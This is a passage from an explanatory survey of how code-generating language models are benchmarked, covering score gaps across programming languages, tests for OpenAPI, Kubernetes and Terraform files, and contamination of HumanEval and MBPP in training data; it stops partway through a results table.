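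Testing several models is the easiest way to narrow down the cause, because a broken problem affects all of them. On *Multi-LCB*, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust on the same tasks. The Rust tasks are therefore solvable, and the first model's gap comes from the model itself, most likely because its training concentrated on Python.

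If all models do worse in a language than in Python, the translation may be faulty, or the models may all have seen little code in that language. To check, an evaluator can list the problems that most models solve in Python and none solve in the other language, then ask an expert to solve them. If the expert's correct solution fails, the translated problem is faulty. This check would have exposed the eight Swift problems quickly, but it misses faults that only some solutions trigger.

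Titov and colleagues recommend reporting the share of programs that crash or fail to compile alongside the pass rate, to separate knowledge of the language from understanding of the task. When they trained CodeLlama-7B on Kotlin exercises, its pass rate rose from 26.1% to 42.2%. Compilation errors and crashes fell by only 3.7 points, while wrong answers fell by 12.4, so most of the gain came from solving the tasks better. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates the two abilities in a similar way. Reasoning was the main obstacle in Python, while writing the code was also a serious obstacle in Rust.

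Compilation errors should be examined before they are attributed to the model. Zheng and colleagues found an unusually high rate of them in Go, which refuses to compile a program with an unused variable or import. Many of the rejected programs had correct logic, and a programmer would fix such an error in seconds. An `AnyHashable` in the prompt can also cause compilation errors, which are then the result of the translation. Giving the model the compiler's message and one more attempt would show how much of a gap in scores comes from small mistakes.

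The prompt format and the test harness can also create score gaps between languages. Argument names, for example, added eight points in Perl. On *Multi-LCB*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, so a model that can write one can write the other. The JavaScript programs probably failed because of something like how they read their input. An evaluator can check this by rerunning the tests after rewording the instructions or supplying the code that reads the input.

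None of these checks shows whether the tasks suit the language. A model could pass every HumanEval problem in Swift without ever writing a protocol. Only tasks written by people who work in the language can test that, and 28 problems are too few to separate models of similar strength. To compare two languages with such tasks, an evaluator would also need the tasks to be similarly difficult in both, which could be checked by timing experienced programmers in each language as they solve them.

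## Configuration files and API specifications

A function-level benchmark calls a function with an input and checks what it returns. Many files in a software project contain nothing to call. They describe the state a system should be in or the requests a service accepts, and other software reads the description and acts on it. Four technologies matter here:

- YAML is a text format for nested data, in which indentation shows which items belong together.
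- OpenAPI is a standard format for describing a web API, meaning the requests that a service accepts from other programs and the responses it gives.
- Kubernetes is a system that runs applications across a group of machines, following configuration files that are mostly in YAML.
- Terraform is a tool for infrastructure as code. It reads files that describe the servers, networks and permissions a cloud system should have, and creates whatever is missing.

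This invented fragment of an OpenAPI definition describes a request for a list of orders, with a number called `limit` that can be at most 100:

```yaml
/orders:
  get:
    parameters:
      - name: limit
        in: query
        schema:
          type: integer
          maximum: 100
```

The fragment contains no code that looks up orders, so a test cannot set `limit` to 5 and count the orders returned. A separate program would have to return them, and programmers often write the definition before that program exists. MultiPL-E's translators don't help either, because they handle tests that compare a function's result with a first-order value. Here the model's whole answer is a first-order value, and there is no function to test.

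### Filling gaps in OpenAPI definitions

Petryshyn and Lukoševičius (2024), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for OpenAPI Code Completion*, argue that methods such as HumanEval and MultiPL-E "can not be easily extended" to OpenAPI because it is a data format and not a programming language. They built a benchmark from ten public definitions, between 3,121 and 43,540 lines long, by removing ten passages from each. Each passage starts at a random point in a line and runs for about ten lines, roughly enough for one parameter or response. The model has to fill the gap using text from before and after it. To reduce the chance that the answers were in a model's training data, they chose recent definitions and left out any found in The Stack, a large public collection of code.

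A completion is valid if the resulting file follows OpenAPI's rules, and correct if it also means the same as the original passage. A program called Oasdiff checks this by computing the semantic difference between the two definitions, so field order and the use of quotation marks don't matter. The benchmark also ignores changes to titles, summaries and descriptions, and changes to example data that keep its structure.

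GitHub's autocomplete tool Copilot filled 29 of the 100 gaps correctly, and 68 of its completions were valid. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama got 36 correct and 63 valid. After further training on 990 other OpenAPI definitions, it got at most 45 correct.

The 45% peak overstates the benefit of the training because it is the best result from the several lengths of surrounding text that Petryshyn and Lukoševičius tried. Averaged over all the lengths, the trained model was correct 32.0% of the time and the original 31.1%. The difference is small because the training made the model worse when the prompt was short. With 100 passages, each score has a standard error of nearly five points, so the seven-point gap between Copilot and the original Code Llama could easily be due to chance.

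The larger problem is that the benchmark again compares an answer with a single reference. Oasdiff does this much better than a text-similarity score because it ignores differences of form, but it cannot accept a different design. If the missing lines contained `maximum: 100` and the model writes `maximum: 50`, the benchmark counts the completion as wrong, although the API would be just as sensible. It also penalizes the model for describing a useful parameter that the original author put elsewhere or never thought of.

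The surrounding text sometimes determines what belongs in a gap, for instance when every request in the file lists the same error responses, but in other cases even an expert could only guess. Petryshyn and Lukoševičius did not test how many gaps a person could fill, so the highest realistic score is unknown. The share of Copilot's completions that a programmer would accept lies between the 29% that matched the original and the 68% that were valid.

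### Testing a file on a running system

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CloudEval-YAML*, took the opposite approach and ran the files. They wrote 337 problems by hand, mostly about Kubernetes, and added a shortened version and a Chinese translation of each, which makes 1,011. Each problem comes with a test script. One asks for a configuration that runs the web server nginx on every machine in a cluster and makes it reachable on port 5000. The script does the following:

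1. It loads the model's file into a small Kubernetes cluster on the test machine and waits up to 60 seconds for the server to start.
2. It sends a web request to port 5000 and requires the standard code for success.
3. It checks that two environment variables (named settings that a program can read) exist.
4. It checks the limits on processor and memory use.

The second step is close to an ordinary unit test. The configuration file and Kubernetes together behave like a program that takes the web request as input and returns the response as output. So evaluators can test a file in a data format by execution if some program carries out what the file describes and they have the resources to run that program.

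GPT-4's files passed the script on 51.5% of the problems, but only 19.8% of its files contained the same data as the reference. At least 62% of its passing files therefore differed from the reference, and a benchmark that required a match would have rejected them. Some differences are trivial, such as an object's name, and a comparison as tolerant as the OpenAPI one would have accepted more of these files. This is still the best available measure of how many working answers a benchmark can reject by comparing them with a single reference.

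The results also differ from those on HumanEval, where WizardCoder 34B had tied with ChatGPT. What appears to be the same model scored 5.6% on CloudEval-YAML, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 41.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest that models specialised in code may have done poorly because of their training data, but they did not investigate further.

The test scripts have the same weaknesses as HumanEval's unit tests. In the nginx problem, the script checks the names of the environment variables but not their values, so a file with the wrong address in one of them would pass. A correct file can also fail. The prompt specifies a processor and memory *request* (the amount Kubernetes reserves for a program), but the script checks the *limit* (the most the program may use), so a file that sets only the request fails.

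Another of the three problems that Xu and colleagues print in full is to correct a faulty file for an object named `test-ingress`. The script checks for an object named `minimal-ingress`, the name in the reference solution, so a model that repairs the file but keeps the original name fails.

Running the scripts also takes much longer than comparing text. Running all 1,011 problems took more than ten hours on one machine, or half an hour on 64, whereas the text comparisons took 22 seconds. Each run cost only $1.31 to $8.41, including the model. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid running the scripts by training a classifier to predict the outcome from the similarity scores. The classifier mostly ranked the models correctly, but its estimate of a model's pass rate could be off by as much as 80%.

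CloudEval-YAML answers only part of Petryshyn and Lukoševičius's claim. An evaluator could, in a sense, run an OpenAPI definition by generating a mock service from it and sending requests. But the mock service would return whatever the definition describes, so the tests would need a separate statement of what the API is supposed to offer. BaxBench has such a statement, but it tests the program behind a fixed web interface, not the description of the interface. The masked passages come with no instructions, so for this kind of autocompletion the missing requirement is a bigger obstacle than the data format. If a prompt specified which request to add and which parameters it needs, tests could accept any definition that includes them, whatever its design.

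### Checking a Terraform plan

A Terraform file is harder to run than a Kubernetes one because the resources it describes exist only in a cloud company's data centres. Creating them requires an account and can take from minutes to hours. *IaC-Eval*, by Kon, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Cisco, therefore evaluates files without deploying them. Published in 2024, it has 458 tasks for Amazon's cloud, AWS, and each file goes through three checks:

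1. **Syntax and schema.** Terraform reads the file and compares it with the schema, the list of resource types and fields that AWS's plugin for Terraform accepts.
2. **Plan.** Terraform works out which resources it would create and how they depend on one another.
3. **Policy.** A program called Open Policy Agent checks the plan against conditions that an expert wrote for this task in a language called Rego.

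The original benchmark performs the first two checks with a single command, `terraform plan`. The policy check makes the benchmark more than a test of whether the file is well formed. One task asks for a database with a proxy (a component that shares connections between users) and specifies a timeout. The policy requires a proxy with a timeout between 1,800 and 3,600 seconds. Any file that meets these conditions passes, however it is laid out, whereas a reference accepts only one solution.

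Like unit tests, policies are incomplete. Kon and colleagues check only that the role giving the proxy its permissions exists and that its list of permissions is not empty, so a role with the wrong permissions would pass.

GPT-4 scored 19.36% on IaC-Eval, compared with 86.6% on EvalPlus's Python problems. This was presumably a later version of GPT-4 than the one Liu and colleagues tested, which scored lower. WizardCoder 33B scored 8.9%, compared with 73.2% in Python. Kon and colleagues report that the policies rejected about half of the programs that planning alone would have accepted.

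They attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the domain. AWS offers more than 200 services, each with its own options, and public code contains far less Terraform than Python. Both explanations are plausible, but later work showed that flaws in the benchmark also lowered the scores.

### An audit and a repaired version

Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, ran IaC-Eval's reference files. Of these, 89% passed the step in which Terraform downloads its plugins, and only 59% passed planning. Causes of failure included syntax errors, missing files and settings that AWS's plugin no longer supports.

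These broken files, like HumanEval's wrong reference solutions, do not directly lower a model's score, but broken policies do. Nekrasov and colleagues corrected 117 of the 458 policies (26%) because they contained errors or were so strict that only the reference file's approach could pass. The score of 19.36% was therefore probably too low, but nobody has rerun the same GPT-4 on the corrected tasks to measure by how much.

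On their corrected version, which replaces AWS with a program that imitates it on a local computer, GPT-4o passed 27.1% of the tasks. Of the 458 files, 288 failed before the policy check and 46 failed the check itself. The 288 earlier failures produced 774 error messages, 326 of them about an argument that the resource does not have. When Nekrasov and colleagues gave the model relevant facts about AWS's resources, the overall success rate rose to as much as 62.6%, so many of the failures came from missing facts.

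*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) presents a smaller repaired version with 186 tasks, current versions of Terraform and AWS's plugin, and newly checked reference files. The paper reports schema failures separately from planning failures. The table shows how many tasks each model passed in one attempt without access to documentation, and where it failed the rest.

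| Model | Passed | Failed schema | Failed plan | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 116 (62.4%) | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (41.4%) | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26 (14.0%) | 144 | 7 | 9 |

More of GPT-5.4's files failed the policy check than GPT-4o's, but only because more of them reached it. For each model, 19% of the files that reached the check failed it. GPT-5.4's entire advantage comes from the earlier stages, mainly because it more often uses fields that exist. A single pass rate would not show this, and the number of policy failures alone could suggest that the newer model is worse at following instructions.

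The planning failures barely differ between models, and the test harness causes some of them. Four tasks that no single-attempt method solved involve a cloud function whose code is in a zip file. Terraform has to read that file during planning, but the harness does not supply it.

### Showing the model the policy

A model can fail a policy check because it cannot write the right configuration or because the prompt never mentioned what the policy requires. Jouini tested GPT-4o to separate these causes. Jouini first let the model look up documentation and correct its answer up to three times after seeing error messages, which raised its score to 84.4%. Fourteen of the remaining failures were at the policy stage. Jouini then added the text of each task's policy to the prompt and ran the tasks again.

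Eleven of the fourteen now passed. According to Jouini, their policies required particular labels, such as a storage bucket called `example`, that the prompt had not given. These labels are only names inside the Terraform file, so the rejected configurations would have worked just as well. The other three failures came from defects in the benchmark. Two policies contradicted themselves, and the third checked the wrong part of the plan. So none of the fourteen failures is good evidence that GPT-4o could not write the configuration.

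Showing the model a policy can reveal more than a name. Six tasks that had failed at the schema stage also passed once the model could see the policy, presumably because the text contains the correct resource and field names. Passing after reading the policy also does not show that the model could have worked out a reasonable requirement by itself. If a policy required encryption for a database of medical records, for example, many people would expect a competent engineer to add it without being told. The argument that the prompts were under-specified therefore rests mainly on what the eleven policies required, not on whether the model passed.

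HumanEval avoids this problem by giving the function's name in the signature. A Terraform prompt in ordinary English has no signature, so the policy's author has to either state every required name in the prompt or write the policy to find resources by type. Jouini recommends keeping requirements about names separate from requirements about the infrastructure.

With the policies visible, GPT-4o's score rose to 93.0%. That figure is not comparable with ordinary scores, but it suggests that a 2024 model could solve almost all of the benchmark when it had all the relevant information. Jouini did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5.4. If most of GPT-5.4's 28 policy failures also came from not seeing the policies, its score of 62.4% is well below what it can do too.

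### Unit tests for code that generates configuration

Some programmers define infrastructure in an ordinary programming language. With Amazon's Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a Python program can describe resources using loops and conditions. Running the program produces a CloudFormation template, a YAML or JSON file that AWS uses to create the resources. Much of the function-level method applies again, because a test can run the program and inspect its output as plain data.

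*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on changing existing CDK projects, which average ten files. Each of the 100 tasks gives the model a project and an instruction, such as to add an API with a resource named `items` that accepts new entries. The harness inserts the model's code, generates the project's template and runs unit tests on it without deploying anything.

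The tasks were built in a way that addresses some of the faults in earlier benchmarks. A language model proposed each task, and two other models checked whether the prompt mentioned everything the tests required and whether the tests allowed different implementations. Engineers then reviewed the result. The example prompts give exact names where the names matter. The work was still slow, at about five tasks per engineer per day, partly because most public infrastructure projects have no tests to reuse.

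Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score with one attempt, 34% in a single run, but it averaged 28.8% over five runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 26.4%, but it solved 47% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with Claude's 41%. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do.

A second attempt after seeing the test results raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 64%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% when it could also consult documentation. Tarasova and colleagues warn that these gains may be overstated, because a failed test often prints the expected value and the model can copy it. A programmer who doesn't yet have a correct template would not see those values.

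The tests cover only the generated template. AWS could still refuse to create the resources, and a template that passes may be wasteful or insecure.

### What validity, deployability and intent establish

The benchmarks test whether a file is well formed, whether a system can apply it, and whether it does what the user wanted. The table lists the checks they use.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Main cost |
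|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The fields exist and have allowed types | Whether the file fits the request | Very little |
| Plan | References between resources work | Rules that only the cloud enforces | A cloud account or an emulator |
| Deployment | The system accepts the file | Whether it creates the right things | Time, fees and clean-up |
| Policy applied to a plan | The written conditions hold | Conditions nobody wrote, and behaviour in use | Expert time for every task |
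| Script on a running system | It responds correctly to the requests tried | Everything the script doesn't try | Deployment plus expert time |

Checks of form can go well beyond syntax. Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, test Kubernetes files in four stages. The file must be correct YAML, match the Kubernetes schema with no unknown fields, be consistent across resources and have no critical security problems. The third stage checks, for example, that a service that forwards traffic points to an application described in the file.

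A model with only 1.5 billion parameters passed all four stages on 183 of 200 test requests (91.5%) after training on examples that had passed the same checks. None of the stages compares the file with the request, so a model that returned the same flawless file every time would score 100%. The result therefore does not show that the model is better than GPT-4 was on CloudEval-YAML. Kozachok and colleagues also did not load the files into a cluster, and the test requests came from the same artificial source as the training examples.

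Most of the model's improvement came from formatting. A stricter prompt, which forbade any text outside the YAML, and a higher limit on response length raised the pass rate from 82% to 91% without further training.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, deployed models' CloudFormation templates to a real AWS account for 153 tasks. They chose this format over Terraform because AWS can remove in one step everything a template created, even after a failed deployment. Of the templates that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed to deploy. A static check cannot detect, for instance, that a region does not offer a service or that a machine image has been withdrawn.

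However, a failed deployment doesn't always mean the template is bad. The most common error, about 15% of the total, was a parameter without a value. Models sometimes left a value blank because the prompt did not supply the information, such as the email address that should receive alerts. A user would fill in the address, but the harness deployed the template as it was. Templates written by people often failed too. Zhang and colleagues collected 465 public templates that passed the syntax check, and only 200 remained after they tried to deploy them.

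With repeated error messages and hints from an engineer, every model produced a deployable template for more than 90% of the tasks. But in a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the final templates, on average, had all the resources and settings that an expert considered necessary. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle to produce what users want. Jouini's experiment is a reason to check how many of those settings the prompts had mentioned.

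To check whether a file does what the user asked, someone has to write down what counts as fulfilling the request, unless a language model judges it. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran all 458 IaC-Eval prompts with models from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-5.1 rate how well each file met the request. Most files from the newest OpenAI models got the top score of five, but Hase and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 may favour other OpenAI models.

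Such ratings can be far too high. When Kon and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge in 2024, it approved 61.8% of GPT-4's own Terraform files, while the benchmark passed 19.4%. Faulty policies explain only part of this 42-point gap. They affected 26% of the tasks, so even if the judge had been right about all of these, a gap of at least 16 points would remain. A judge that only reads a file can easily miss that a field doesn't exist, an error Terraform would reject immediately.

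**Security.** A file can pass all of these checks and still be dangerous to use. Some of the newer models that Hase and colleagues tested produced valid files for 80% to 90% of the prompts within a few retries, but an automatic security checker found about five to fifteen violations per file. About 70% of these were minor, and files with more resources had more violations, so the count partly reflects file length. Hase and colleagues recommend fixing the violations before any deployment, even a test, because public clouds typically offer no isolated place to test an insecure configuration.

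Expert time is a much larger expense for these benchmarks than computing and cloud services. IaC-Eval took more than 1,720 hours to compile, or nearly four hours per task, and CloudEval-YAML took more than 1,200. Somebody also has to keep checking a Terraform benchmark's prompts, reference files and policies for as long as people use it, because the tasks depend on AWS's plugin and a new version can turn a correct answer into an error. HumanEval's tests from 2021, by contrast, still run because the basic features of Python have hardly changed.

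## Benchmark problems in training data

HumanEval's problems have been public since July 2021, so any later model may have trained on them. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data includes benchmark problems or their solutions. Contamination can raise a model's score without making it better at programming, and the score alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

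Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers search the few open collections for benchmark problems, or train a model on these problems and measure how much its score rises. Neither method measures how much contamination has raised a closed model's score.

### How the problems get there

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, and the median was 99. Many hits were exact copies, which suggests that people had copied the whole benchmark into their repositories. Training data collected from GitHub will include some of these copies unless a filter removes them. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which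 found that 25% of HumanEval was in the training data.

Testing a model can also leak the problems. An evaluator who runs a benchmark through a company's online service sends every prompt to the company, which may use some of them to train its next model. To look for signs of this, Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model the beginnings of several HumanEval descriptions. One prompt gave the function name `is_happy` and asked for a check on a string, then stopped. The model continued by defining a happy string as one with at least three letters in which every three consecutive letters differ. Nobody could guess that rule from the name, so the model had almost certainly seen the problem, though the test can't show how. Another case is weaker evidence because the prompt mentioned HumanEval by name and the model still left out half of the condition.

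Similar code can also arise independently, because a short task has only a few natural solutions. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, give an example from MBPP. The task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the reference solution compares the list's length with the length of the corresponding set. A function called `is_simple` in the code collection The Stack does the same for a graph, and its author probably did not know about MBPP.

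Language models now write much of the data that developers use to train other models on code. In a typical process, a developer collects programming prompts, has a model write solutions and tests, and keeps the solutions that pass. If the prompts include a HumanEval problem, or the model has memorised one, the problem can reappear in the new data in altered form. Matton and colleagues found HumanEval problem 12, which asks for the longest string in a list, in the synthetic dataset evol-instruct, with a reworded description but the same function name and signature. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, another synthetic dataset.

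When Matton and colleagues added the evol-instruct dataset to the training of Cohere's Command R model, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score did not change on LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 new problems that they paid programmers to write. Benchmark problems leaked into evol-instruct could explain this pattern, but so could training on the dataset's many short exercises.

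A benchmark can stop being an independent test even if none of its text enters the training data. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best HumanEval score. If ten versions are equally good and random errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Matton and colleagues compare this practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result.

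### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

How easily a developer can remove a benchmark problem from training data depends on how closely the training item resembles it.

- An **exact duplicate** contains the problem word for word, like the HumanEval file in a copied repository.
- A **near duplicate** has small changes. MBPP's solution for writing a number as a sum of as few squares as possible appears in The Stack with a slightly different function name and with most lines turned into comments.
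- A **semantic duplicate** poses or solves the same task in different words or code. MBPP's problem 297 is to flatten a nested list, and its reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a training item that does the same job with a function that calls itself. The two programs share almost no text.

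Most filters look for text shared with a benchmark. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 consecutive words in common, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for 50 consecutive characters. Such filters catch exact copies but can miss problems with reworded descriptions or renamed variables.

Yang and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from duplicates of this kind. They had a language model rewrite the HumanEval solutions in a different style, with different names, until a text filter no longer detected them. After training on these rewritten solutions, the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama went from 36.0% to 81.1% on the original benchmark, higher than the 67.0% they list for GPT-4. This is close to a worst case, since the additional training consisted entirely of benchmark problems, which are a tiny fraction of ordinary training data.

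### Overlap in The Pile and The Stack

Riddell and colleagues made one of the first systematic measurements, for models from 2022 and 2023. They looked for HumanEval's and MBPP's reference solutions in the GitHub part of The Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and in the Python part of The Stack. The search had two steps:

1. They moved a window the length of the solution through every file, one character at a time, and computed the edit distance at each position. This is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted it to a similarity score from 0 to 100 and kept the 500 best matches per problem.
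2. They compared each of the 500 with the solution using Dolos, a program for detecting plagiarism in student code. Dolos compares syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its layout or the names of its variables.

The higher of the two scores counted. The program with the commented-out lines scored 91 on edit distance but 0 on syntax trees, because comments are not part of a program's structure. The `is_simple` function scored 79 on edit distance and 93 on syntax trees.

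A score of 100 counted as a perfect match. The Pile contained perfect matches for 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions (20 problems) and The Stack for 18.9% (31 problems), although The Stack had already been through a text filter meant to remove both benchmarks. For MBPP, the figures were 3.6% in The Pile and 20.8% in The Stack. The table shows HumanEval scores with and without the matched problems.

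| Model | Training data | All problems | Matched problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | The Stack | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | The Pile | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | 9.8% | 4.2% |

StarCoderBase solved 20 of the 31 matched problems but only 30 of the other 133.

Code can receive a perfect similarity score without being a copy. One MBPP solution counts the positive numbers in a list, and Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function that counts the numbers that are zero or less. The search also missed solutions that differ from the reference or are written in another programming language. The true overlap could therefore be higher or lower than these percentages.

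Riddell and colleagues provide good evidence that seeing solutions during training helped StarCoderBase on MBPP. Its training data, The Stack, contained matches for 104 of the 500 problems. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of those 104 and 33.8% of the rest. The matched problems might have been easier, since a solution that many people have written is likely to be short and obvious. To test this, the researchers gave the same problems to CodeGen-NL, which was trained on The Pile, where only two of the 104 had matches. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, less than its overall score of 19.6%, so the matched problems were not easier for a model whose training data lacked nearly all of the solutions.

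The same test doesn't work for HumanEval because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in The Pile also had one in The Stack, which leaves too few problems that only one group of models had seen. Some of StarCoderBase's drop from 30.5% to 22.6% may therefore come from removing easy problems.

A model can still fail a problem after training on its solution. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) + .... Programs similar to its solution appeared at least ten times in The Stack, which was used to train StarCoderBase, but the model added up every number below n. A model that sees code without its description may not learn which problem the code solves. *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, a 2025 study of several coding tasks, therefore separately tests "paired contamination", where a task's input and output appear together in one training item. A copy of HumanEval's own file contains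 such pairs.

### Whether contamination changes the ranking

A contaminated benchmark can still rank models correctly if they all benefit about equally from the contamination. Riddell and colleagues found that their three models kept the same order after they removed the matched problems, although some gaps shrank. On MBPP, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia fell from 23.8 to 13.9 points when they also removed problems with looser matches. They warned against generalising from three models. StarCoderBase scored about twice as high as the other two before any problems were removed, so the order was unlikely to change.

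Matton and colleagues compared 28 models on HumanEval and LBPP and found that the ranking changed between the two. The table shows four of the models whose rank changed.

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1st to 5th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3rd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8th to 14th |
| Qwen 2 72B | 74% | 42% | 11th to 7th |

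The two rankings are still very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 and no model moving more than six places. With 161 problems, each LBPP score has a standard error of up to four points, so many of the smaller moves could be due to chance. Mistral Large went from four points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14 behind, which is probably too large a change to be due to chance.

Difficulty could also cause such a swing, because LBPP is harder by design. The programmers who wrote its problems all had experience in competitive programming, and they had to find problems that a strong model at Cohere could not solve. A model that is good at easy problems and poor at hard ones would drop in rank even if it had never seen HumanEval. The two results are also compatible, since one study removed problems from a benchmark and the other replaced it.

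Jain and colleagues reduced the effect of difficulty by comparing models' HumanEval+ scores with their scores on LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems. The correlation was only 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Base models and closed models scored about the same on both benchmarks, while many open models with further training scored much higher on HumanEval+. For example, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter chat model scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy contest problems.

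The base models did not show this gap, so it must mostly come from later training, where developers use synthetic data such as evol-instruct. But the gap, like SwiftEval's correlations, could reflect either memorised answers or extensive practice on short Python exercises.

### Semantic duplicates in the data of a current model

Riddell and colleagues' search could not detect solutions that take a different approach from the reference. Spiesberger and colleagues included such solutions in their search of the training data for the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from the later stages, about 260 GB of text.

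They converted every training item and every benchmark problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. For each MBPP problem, they took training items from the 0.1% with the most similar embeddings. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each item posed the same task or a harder one that includes it, and a stronger Gemini model to check the flagged pairs.

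Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate. For problems from Codeforces, the share was 75.9%.

The judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain the 100% figure. They could have produced a false duplicate for nearly every problem, because the judge examined at least 100 items per problem and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a manual check. But about 40% of the sampled MBPP pairs were duplicates, far more than the error rate, and for about 90% of the problems the single most similar item was a duplicate.

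Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several published filters to the duplicate pairs. The filter from GPT-4's developers removed 0.27% of the MBPP pairs, the one for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.04%, and all the filters combined removed 0.57%. These figures are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed many of the duplicates that a text filter can catch. The experiment does show that such filters miss almost all of the duplicates that remain.

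To measure how duplicates affect scores, researchers split MBPP into two halves of about 210 problems, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. HumanEval served as a control to show whether any gain extended beyond MBPP.

| Additional training | Half with duplicates | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
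| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact duplicates raised the score by 16.6 points on the problems the model had trained on and by 2.4 on the others, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on problems with duplicates in the additional training and by 7.2 on those without. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain of 7.2 could be chance. The paper also measures both gains from the same starting score of 46.4%, so a difference in difficulty between the two halves of the problem set would distort them.

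The paper's title refers to gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MBPP doesn't fit that description, because the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points. One possible reason is that the two benchmarks are so alike that practice on one also prepares a model for the other. Another is that the model saw more, and more varied, good Python, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five new descriptions and five new solutions for each problem. A test with equally varied solutions to unrelated problems could distinguish between these explanations.

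The 100% figure applies only to MBPP, because the study did not search Olmo 3's data for duplicates of HumanEval problems. A high figure for HumanEval would not be surprising, since many of its tasks are common exercises.

The experiments outside programming gave mixed results. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, training on duplicates of half the stories raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one version lowered the score. MuSR's stories all have the same underlying structure, so training on some of them probably improves a model's accuracy on the rest, while HumanEval's problems have less in common.

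In another MuSR experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to match the amount of duplication in real data. They estimated from MBPP that four in every 10,000 training items duplicate a given problem, and they added duplicates of half of the stories at that rate. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the stories than versions trained on clean data. The rate may be too high, because it would mean that about a tenth of all training items duplicate one of the 257 MBPP problems in the test set, unless many items match several problems at once.

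### When similar code counts as contamination

When a task is common in ordinary code, people can reasonably disagree about whether its presence in the training data is a fault. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may want training to cover every common task. A programmer who needs to flatten a list, for example, benefits from a model that has seen it done many times. Matton and colleagues add that the number of short, self-contained exercises is limited, and that synthetic data may already cover most of them. In that case, a high score correctly shows that a model can do such exercises, but it is weak evidence about tasks that have no counterpart in the training data.

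*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a benchmark problem appears in the training data with three levels of overlap. Suppose the benchmark task is to return the largest number in a list.

- *Functionally identical*: the training task is to find the largest number in an array.
- *Nearly identical*: the training task is to return the largest number and its position.
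- *Shared logic*: the tasks have different goals but need the same method.

Their system, TRACER, rewrites all task descriptions in a standard format, uses embeddings to discard pairs that are clearly unrelated, and has a language model assign one of the levels to each remaining pair. Finally, it removes trivial tasks, such as computing a sum.

Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 pairs they had labelled by hand, drawn from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench and three training datasets. The table shows how well TRACER and two earlier methods separated related from unrelated pairs.

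| Method | Flagged pairs that were related | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 93% | 91% |
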